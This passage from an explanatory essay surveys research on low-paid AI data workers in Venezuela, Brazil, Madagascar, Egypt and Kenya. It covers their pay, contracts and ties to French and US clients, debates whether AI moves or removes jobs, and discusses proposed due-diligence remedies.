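| Where respondents worked | Microworkers, Clickworker | Microworkers | Local companies | Foule Factory |
| Questionnaires | 283 | 477 | 296 | 908 |
| Gender | Two thirds men | Almost two thirds women | Over two thirds men | 56% women |
| Age | 70% under 35 | Similar to Venezuela | About 90% under 35 | Almost two thirds 25 to 44 |
| Education | Over half have a degree | As many with a degree as with secondary school only | Three quarters have higher education | Two in five have a degree |
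| Role of the income | Main income for three quarters | Only income for about a third | Usually a regular wage | Extra income for over two thirds |

Venezuela and Brazil are the easiest to compare, because the researchers used nearly the same questionnaire and recruited in both countries on Microworkers. The workers still differ a lot. Venezuela's economic crisis has affected almost everyone, including engineers and computing graduates. Inflation has destroyed the value of local wages, so even badly paid tasks have become attractive because platforms pay in hard currency. Many Venezuelans do them full time, sometimes starting very early to match their clients' office hours.

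In Brazil, data work is more often a supplement for people on the margins of the formal job market. About 40% of respondents were unemployed, had no occupation or worked informally, and their average family income was about 30% below that of the general population. Women were more often unemployed and had children to look after more often.

Le Ludec and his co-authors conclude that AI companies find cheap labour wherever people are at a disadvantage, whether across a whole country or in one group within it. Their surveys are good evidence of why people accept the work, but weaker evidence of how clients choose a country, because the respondents were workers.

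The two publications give rates for some tasks in Venezuela but no average earnings. Solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, usually paid 0.50 to 1.50 dollars per thousand. Someone who solved one every ten seconds without a break would earn 18 to 54 cents an hour. A set of selfies for training facial recognition paid 3 to 5 dollars, but workers worried about what else might happen to the pictures.

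Malagasy employees have steadier pay, though about half of it is a bonus tied to performance targets. Their job security is less clear. In The Conversation, Le Ludec and Cornet wrote that workers in the formal economy were generally permanent staff. Tubaro and colleagues, who had done more interviews by then, say that contracts are often short-term and late payment is common. Perhaps the additional interviews included people at less stable companies.

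### Why Venezuelans use platforms and Malagasy workers have employers

Few people in Madagascar work from home for international platforms. Expensive internet access is part of the reason, but Venezuelans work from home despite slow connections, old computers and frequent power cuts. The bigger difference between the two countries is that Madagascar already had companies that could take on the work.

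Malagasy call centres and similar businesses have served foreign clients since the 1990s. According to Le Ludec and Cornet, these businesses benefited from tax-free zones that the government created in 1989 for the textile industry. French digital publishers were among the first to open offices. When French start-ups began to need annotation, these companies could add it to their existing services, and they already had offices, computers and an internet connection for their staff to share. French people still own 26 of the 48 digital services companies in the zones, while Malagasy people own nine.

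Language strengthens the connection. About 26% of people in Madagascar speak French, often as a second language, and the companies recruit graduates who speak it well enough to follow a French annotation guide and discuss problems with the client. Le Ludec and Cornet use the researcher Jan Padios's term "colonial recall" for this pattern, in which former colonies supply business services to the countries that once ruled them.

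Venezuela had no such industry. Between 2005 and 2010, computing services made up 0.02% of its exports, partly because the country could rely on oil. When the economy collapsed, it had many educated people with digital skills but few local companies with foreign clients. Platforms gave these people direct access to clients, mainly in the United States.

Platforms could easily restrict this access. One temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly to make the workforce more diverse and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Tubaro and colleagues blame the quality problems on outdated computers and unreliable electricity. Some workers wrote scripts to get around the limit or used software to hide their location, at the risk of losing their accounts. They shared these methods with one another, and in much of the country families, friends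 and neighbours had come to do data work together.

The type of task also matters. The researchers found simple data preparation in all three countries, but in Madagascar they found verification only in formal companies. That fits clients' preference for lasting relationships when data are confidential.

The contrast between the two countries also depends on where the researchers looked. They recruited Venezuelans on platforms and found Malagasy workers through companies, so their samples cannot show how common company work is in Venezuela or platform work is in Madagascar. They did find a mix of the two arrangements in Madagascar, where workers with a good reputation on an international platform take on tasks and share them with relatives and friends in a living room or cybercafé. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that their methods differed too much for a strict comparison, and treat the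 countries as separate case studies.

### Newer evidence from Egypt and Kenya

In Egypt, people do data work both for companies and through online platforms. For the 2025 article, the researchers interviewed managers at three data work companies in Cairo. These three are a small part of a sector whose clients include companies in China and the Gulf. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), a DiPLab report that Le Ludec did not co-write, uses a survey of Egyptians on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker. The survey received 639 complete responses in 2024.

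Egyptian platform workers spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned about 59 dollars a month, well under half the minimum wage of 147 dollars, mainly because their hours were short. The researchers calculated an hourly rate of 1.22 dollars, slightly above the Egyptian average of 1.01. Nearly half of the workers had earned less than 30 dollars in the previous month. Three quarters needed the money to pay their bills, although nearly half had another job. They therefore resemble the French workers in their hours and the Venezuelan workers in their need for the income.

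Men made up 76% of the platform workers, while some of the companies in Cairo employed mostly young, unmarried women. Three companies are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the balance of men and women depends on how clients recruit as well as on the country.

The Egyptian survey shows that a country can have both outsourcing companies and many platform workers. It cannot show whether more people work for the companies or on platforms, because Raymond and colleagues recruited respondents only on platforms.

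For Africa as a whole, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* gives some support to the idea that companies matter. University researchers and members of the African Content Moderators Union found that the companies they identified operate in 43 of the continent's 55 countries and mostly serve North American and European clients. They also received 81 questionnaires from current and former workers, 67 of whom said where they worked. Only three of those 67 were fully remote.

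However, the union distributed the questionnaire through its own network. Almost all the respondents who gave a location were in Kenya, and 78 of the 81 were content moderators, so the survey is a poor guide to how many Africans work through platforms. The map's figures for company size are also unreliable, since they include more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore.

Most of the respondents who reported their pay earned between 251 and 500 dollars a month, considerably more than annotators in Madagascar but less than the Kenyan average of 590. Of 63 respondents, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract.

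Kenya also shows the limits of colonial history as an explanation. Many of the respondents had moderated content for companies in the United States, which shares a language with Kenya but never colonised it. Le Ludec and his co-authors trace flows of data work from Africa to Europe, from Latin America to North America and from South-East Asia to the West, and say that only some of these repeat old colonial relationships. They call Latin America's dependence on North American clients a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century US policy of keeping European powers out of the region. Their map is schematic and does not show how much work follows each route.

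### Does AI move jobs or remove them?

In their 2023 article on the canteen checkout and the shoplifting detector, Le Ludec and colleagues conclude that commercial AI sends labour to the Global South and lengthens the outsourcing chain, and that it "does not displace employment by automating service jobs". They reason that products sold as automatic still need human labour, which AI companies contract out to low-wage countries.

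Le Ludec and Cornet's article in The Conversation gives some evidence that the outsourcing is widespread, though it does not make the argument about jobs. They interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies in Paris and found that Malagasy contractors did most of the data work. Hosting companies, French start-ups and Malagasy contractors each take a share of the money before it reaches the workers.

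This is convincing evidence that AI creates work abroad, but AI may still remove jobs in France. The researchers could not settle that question because they had no before-and-after staffing figures.

Whether AI moves jobs or reduces their number depends largely on whether the human labour grows with the number of customers. If people in Antananarivo watch the clips from every store, then each new store needs more of their time, and the work has largely moved. The canteen checkout is different because the same labelled photograph of a dish can serve every canteen that sells it. A hundred canteens could save far more work at the till than the annotators add, so the product could both move jobs and reduce their number. Relocation would also not help a French cashier who loses her job because someone in Madagascar now does part of it.

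Le Ludec and his co-authors were more cautious in a 2025 New Political Economy article, writing that the effects of AI on jobs "remain to be established", particularly the expectation that automation may destroy them. The Journal des anthropologues call for papers, which he also signed, invites research on jobs that digital tools have replaced. Two of his co-authors, Casilli and Tubaro, have since concentrated on job quality, which can worsen without any change in the number of jobs. Their *What is AI Doing to Job Quality?* (2026) argues that AI often intensifies work, increases surveillance and reduces workers' autonomy.

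### Proposed remedies

Le Ludec and Cornet want companies and the public to take data workers into account when discussing ethical AI. They argue that an AI system cannot be truly ethical unless the people who produce it have decent working conditions. They also see a practical reason to examine data work, since the way people do it can introduce bias into the model. In the 2023 article, they and Casilli add that companies should document their annotation and take responsibility for their subcontractors.

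Tubaro and colleagues are more specific about the law. In Europe and North America, reformers often try to have platform workers reclassified as employees. This would do little for workers in Madagascar, many of whom already have an employer. But those employers have little money or bargaining power, and the companies that profit most from the work owe the workers nothing.

The researchers therefore suggest due diligence laws, which make a company responsible for labour standards and human rights throughout its supply chain, including abroad. France already has one, but it applies to large multinationals, and the researchers recognise that it would need changes to cover small AI companies. As it stands, such a law might cover a customer like CanteenCorp, with its 13,000 employees, more easily than a start-up of 50 people. The researchers also call for technology regulation and economic development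 policies suited to each country, ideally coordinated between governments.

Due diligence would be harder to apply to platforms, where a worker may never learn who the client is. For Egypt, Raymond and colleagues recommend that platforms pay at least the minimum wage, limit clients' right to reject finished work and set up a fair way to settle disputes. They also want workers to have access to affordable local banking, because many lose money or wait weeks when they transfer their earnings.

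### The objection from more capable AI

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli studied the two French products in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems have become far more capable since. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best score had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index measures what AI can do and does not directly measure how many people have lost work.

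These advances weaken the argument from 2021 in two ways. A company may now be able to automate a service that needed people behind the scenes in 2021. Annotation is also easier to automate, because a model that already recognises most foods could label the canteen photographs and leave only the doubtful cases to people. If that happens widely, the jobs that moved to Madagascar may disappear from there too.

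Someone still has to check the results, but checking a sample takes much less time than labelling every picture. If companies develop enough new products, total demand for data work can still rise even as each product needs less of it. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?*, a summary of an August 2026 article in The Conversation, describes a growing global workforce that prepares data for technology companies, banks, hospitals and governments. The work is still often low-paid, repetitive and insecure.

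Another possibility is that AI companies now need specialists, such as doctors or programmers, more than they need people to outline vegetables. Casilli disagrees in *Behind every algorithm*. He says that companies have hired some specialists since 2022, but that they are a small minority whom the companies publicise mainly to impress investors. In his experience, most data workers still do fragmented tasks for low pay. His decade of studying these workers makes his account more credible. But his research group often recruits respondents on platforms that offer short tasks, so it would probably meet few of the specialists whom AI companies hire in other ways.

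Casilli's answer is the closest to a reply from the group, but he was speaking for himself. His answer covers who does data work today and leaves open whether better models will require fewer people. The 2023 conclusion is most reliable as a description of some commercial AI products at the time. Supporting it as a general claim about AI and employment would require newer evidence than the two case studies.

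### Is data work invisible?

In their 2023 article for general readers, Le Ludec and Cornet called data workers "the invisible cogs of our digital lives". Many researchers use similar language. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" with their 2019 book of that name. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) complain that the media hardly ever discuss how much AI depends on people.

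Le Ludec returned to the subject in *Looking at "ghost work": revisiting and interrupting the invisibility in data work*, a 2026 chapter for the *Handbook of Critical Data Studies* written with Cornet, Wirth, Torres Cierpe and four others.

Other researchers have questioned the word for different reasons. Casilli prefers to call the work hidden, because anyone who goes to Madagascar, Kenya or Brazil can meet the people who do it. In a 2025 handbook chapter, *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, he also applies the idea to ordinary users of digital platforms. They produce useful data when they post content or respond to advertising, but the platforms present this as leisure or consumption.

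*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, by researchers and union members, raises the more practical objection that calling data workers invisible, or an underclass, can undermine their demand for recognition as skilled professionals. Its survey also suggests that employers do much to keep these workers out of sight. Of 63 respondents, 42 complained of strict confidentiality agreements and 52 said they feared reprisals if they spoke up.
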